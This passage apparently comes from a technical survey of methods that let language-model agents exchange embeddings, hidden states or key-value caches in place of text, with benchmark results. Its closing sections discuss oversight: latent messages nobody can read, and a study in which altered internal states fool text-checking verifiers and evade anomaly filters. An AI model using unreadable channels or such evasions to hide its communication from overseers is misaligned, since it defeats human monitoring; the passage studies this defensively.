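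Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, removed the step in which the model picks a token. Their method, CIPHER, averages the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities:

$$\bar e = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

If the embedding of "left" were (1, 0) and that of "right" (0, 1), the undecided planner would produce the weighted average (0.55, 0.45). The sender adds this average to its own input and continues generating, and the receiver later gets the whole sequence of averages. Neither model needs further training. The models can differ, but they must divide text into the same tokens, because CIPHER computes the average from the receiver's embeddings.

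In the tests, two models debated a question for three rounds, and each revised its answer after receiving the other's. Two copies of LLaMA2-70B, a 2023 model, solved 85.0% of arithmetic problems when they exchanged averages and 81.1% when they exchanged text. On school mathematics the figures were 66.0% and 64.8%, a difference of about two questions in 200. Using averages only where the model was unsure of the next token worked about as well as using them everywhere, and much better than using them only where it was confident. This supports the idea that text loses useful information about the model's uncertainty.

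A person can translate the message by replacing each average with the nearest token. In the example, that gives "left" again, so the translation loses the uncertainty that made the average different from a word.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system that passes hidden states from one agent to another. A planner writes a plan, and the program keeps the last layer's hidden state for every token. It inserts these states into the receiver's input in place of the words.

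The receiver, called the actor, has to learn to use the planner's hidden states. A small network, the adapter, rescales them, and the actor trains on examples of correct output. Some training messages contain ordinary word embeddings in place of some hidden states, which makes them easier to learn from. One term in the training loss pushes the actor to respond differently to a message from another task, so that it doesn't learn to ignore messages. Another keeps its behaviour close to what it would do if given the written plan. With this training, the planner and actor can come from different model families. Without the adapter, the success rate on familiar tasks fell from about 70% to 4%.

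The main test was ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The table gives success rates for an actor based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Message to the actor | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for the whole plan | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Written plan | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Hidden states from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Eight hidden states | 66.4% | 60.5% |

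A message from the wrong task was about as useful as no message, so the actor did use the content of the right one. But a single model trained on complete written plans reached 67.1% and 64.9%, so hidden states were only half a point better on new tasks. On competition mathematics problems, that single model scored 38.4% and Interlat scored 36.9%.

The last row is from Du and colleagues, who trained a separate planner to put its message into eight hidden states. This made messages much faster to produce, but on new tasks the actor did slightly worse than with no message.

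### Sharing the key-value cache

Every layer of a model also computes two lists of numbers for each token, a *key* and a *value*. The model stores these in a *key-value cache* to avoid computing them again. When it processes the next token, each layer compares a list computed from that token with all the earlier keys and mixes the corresponding values, giving most weight to the best matches. A second copy of the model that receives this cache can attend to everything the first copy processed, as if it had processed the text itself.

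In LatentMAS, introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents pass each other internal activations instead of text. All the agents are the same model, and the method needs no training. As *SkillMem* (2026) describes it, each agent gets instructions for a role, such as planner or critic, and then reasons for several steps without producing words. At each step, it converts its last hidden state into its next input. The next agent continues from the cache of activations built up so far, and only the final agent writes text.

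*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) connects models of different families and sizes by training a network called a fuser, which combines the sender's cache with the receiver's. A learned gate for each layer controls whether the sender's information enters there. The method also has to match the models' tokens, since two models may divide the same text differently, and it pairs their layers starting from the last.

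CacheFuse, a method from October 2026, interpolates between the two caches without a trained fuser. According to *Think Before You Speak* (2026), the caches must have the same dimensions, and the tests covered only models with a shared tokenizer. The combination sometimes did better than either model alone.

All these methods need access to a model's internal numbers, so they can't connect commercial models that give customers only text.

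### Sending less of the cache

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that LatentMAS was consistently faster and more accurate than text-based teams and used fewer tokens. However, a full cache is very large. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) notes that it becomes the main source of communication overhead and therefore compresses it. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) send the cache of a single layer.

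Their method, KITE, finds the layer with 350 practice questions. The program first lets the final agent answer with the full cache and records its hidden states $h_t^{\text{full}}$. It then supplies only layer $l$, makes the agent repeat the same answer token by token, and measures how much the hidden states change:

$$D_l = \frac{1}{Td} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| h_t^{\text{full}} - h_t^{\,l} \right\|^2$$

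Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $d$ is the length of a hidden state. The agents send only the layer with the smallest average change. The search runs once per model and requires no training, but all the agents must again be the same model.

Zhang and colleagues compared text, LatentMAS and KITE in teams of four agents. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on four of their seven tasks, with the average time per question:

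| Task | Text | LatentMAS | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 95.1%, 27 s | 93.7%, 7 s | 94.2%, 7 s |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 89.6%, 111 s | 80.5%, 63 s | 88.4%, 57 s |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.0%, 246 s | 46.4%, 88 s | 49.4%, 115 s |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 76.6%, 542 s | 46.6%, 423 s | 63.3%, 601 s |

Across three models and seven tasks, text was more accurate than LatentMAS in 18 of 21 comparisons. This contradicts the earlier claim that LatentMAS consistently beats text, perhaps because the settings differed. Text was more accurate than KITE in 11 of the 21 comparisons, and six of KITE's ten wins were with the smallest model. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 13-point gap between text and KITE on it is a difference of four problems.

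Latent messages saved the most tokens on easy questions, where intermediate text makes up most of the output. On ARC-Challenge, the text team wrote 2,335 tokens per question and KITE's team wrote 513. The saving was smaller on AIME24, from 13,151 tokens to 11,906, because KITE's final agent wrote very long solutions.

Sending more layers generally lowered accuracy. With the full cache, the final agent's next-token predictions were also much less certain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra layers contribute redundant or conflicting information.

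Even KITE's messages are large compared with text. On GPQA with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the agents exchanged 262 million numbers per question with LatentMAS and 7.2 million with KITE. At two bytes per number, that is about 525 and 14 megabytes. The comparison lists text at 15.7 million numbers only because it counts all 2,560 numbers in each token's embedding. The roughly 6,100 tokens themselves would fit into about 25 kilobytes.

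Liao, Smieszek and Ge (2026), in *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems*, shrink the cache by dropping positions instead of layers. Their method, SelectKV, keeps everything inherited from earlier agents and 90% of the current sender's new positions. Among the new positions, it favours those whose keys resemble the sender's final hidden state and those that differ from their neighbours. This made messages almost 10% smaller. In tests with 100 questions per task, accuracy stayed the same on two tasks, fell by one point on three and fell by six points on HumanEval+.

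Some newer models don't keep a full cache. In Qwen3.5, most layers summarise the past in a state of fixed size. HyLaMAS, the second method from Liao and colleagues, passes on these states together with the caches of the remaining layers. Compared with passing text, it produced 53% to 80% fewer tokens and was 1.16 to 2.78 times as fast. Accuracy rose on some tasks and fell on others, but most of the differences were too small to be reliable.

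With Qwen3.5-9B, a single agent was faster than the HyLaMAS team on all six tasks and more accurate on four. In another test on medical questions, the team scored 88% when the agents passed on their full state and 90% when they passed on nothing. The difference wasn't significant, but the final agent evidently didn't need the message.

### When agents hold different evidence

A message should matter more when the receiver lacks information the sender has. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tested this by dividing the evidence for each question among several specialists. A coordinator then answered using either the specialists' short written statements or their full caches.

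On 7,405 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts, Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right answer 52.8% of the time with caches and 37.8% with text. On another 65 problems, Qwen3-4B scored 33.8% with caches and 23.1% with text, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate test on the same 65 problems, the team using caches answered 21 correctly, and 10 of these answers became wrong without one particular specialist, so the caches carried evidence that the coordinator used.

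The comparison put text at a disadvantage, though, because the runs on the 65 problems limited generated text to 32 tokens, while a cache gave the coordinator access to everything the specialist had processed. A single model that received all the evidence as text scored 27.7%, solving only four fewer problems than the latent team. The results show that a full cache beats a short summary, but a manager using text could also forward the evidence instead of summarizing it.

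### Which speed-ups are comparable

Speed claims use different baselines. The HyLaMAS figures compare latent messages with text on the same model, tasks and hardware. Du and colleagues report that Interlat is up to 24 times faster, cutting the time per message from 9.19 to 0.39 seconds, but this compares a latent message of eight hidden states with a full-length one. Liu nevertheless lists it as a gain over text. Interlat collects its full-length message while the planner writes, so writing the plan would probably take about as long. Other methods in the survey shorten the wait for the first token by a factor of 4.7 to 136, compared with reprocessing the whole context.

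Liu therefore accepts speed-ups only as evidence within the study that measured them, and doesn't rank the methods by speed. A latent message saves time only if

$$t_{\text{saved}} > t_{\text{setup}} + \frac{S}{B} + t_{\text{align}} + t_{\text{inject}}$$

where $S$ is the size of the message, $B$ is the speed of the connection, and the other terms on the right are the times for preparing the transfer, adapting the message and inserting it into the receiver.

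On the 65 problems, Brito and Baquero estimate that the latent team takes 2.38 seconds per question and the text team takes 3.01. The caches total about 279 megabytes per question. That may be acceptable within one computer, but a network connection that carries 125 megabytes a second would take 2.2 seconds to transfer them, which is more than the 0.63 seconds saved.

### Judging a message that nobody can read

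When a subgoal is written as text, a judge can check the result against it, and a person can read it later in a log. If the fork ends up on the right, that person can tell from the log whether the planner specified the wrong side or the controller failed to follow the instruction. If the planner sends activations instead, these two errors look the same from outside. The activations can also be logged, but after a model update there may be no part of the agent that can still use them.

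To test a latent message, a third party can use a model to decode it into words, but the decoder may be wrong or leave something out, as the translation of CIPHER's averages does. It can also compare how the receiver behaves when given the message, a message from another task, or no message, as Du and colleagues did. That shows whether the message affects the receiver's behavior, but not whether it means something specific, such as "left of the plate".

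Checking the text sent alongside internal activations isn't enough to detect tampering. Brito and Baquero altered the internal state that one specialist sent, while its written statement still looked plausible. Some of the alterations made almost every answer wrong, and a verifier that checked only the statements missed them. A filter for abnormal numbers caught crude alterations but not ones designed to evade it.

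A cryptographic code attached to each message was more reliable at the narrower job of detecting changes made after the message left the specialist. The check accepted all 774 honest messages in the test and rejected all 295 altered ones. But it can't show that the original message was correct, because a specialist can attach a valid code to a misleading state.

None of these experiments gave the receiver both a subgoal and a test for whether it had been met. In the debates and chains of agents, the messages were shared context for one final answer, which a benchmark scored. Interlat comes closest, because its planner sends a plan to an agent that acts. But ALFWorld scores only the completed task, so an actor that ignored a bad plan and succeeded would still get full credit. So the results don't show whether a worker can tell from a latent message when to stop, when to retry or when an order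 is impossible.

HIRO's subgoals were lists of numbers, but other parts of the agent could check the result because a fixed rule tied those numbers to sensor readings. Hidden states and caches are also numbers, but they come without such a rule. Models can exchange them without developing a code from nothing, as users of the learned protocols had to, but only if the models already share internal representations or a trained adapter connects them.

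Where people need to check the exchange, Liu recommends combining a concise written statement for oversight with a latent message for the detail. A planner could write "put the fork to the left of the plate" and add a latent message about the exact spot and a nearby glass. The judge would check the result against the written sentence, so the worker's reward wouldn't depend on a standard that nobody can read.

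The two parts of the message must also have the same meaning. The code that Brito and Baquero used covers both the statement and the internal state, so it shows that they belong together, but not that they agree. If the latent part directs the controller to the right side of the plate and the statement specifies a different place, the judge will correctly report a failure but may attribute the planner's mistake to the controller.
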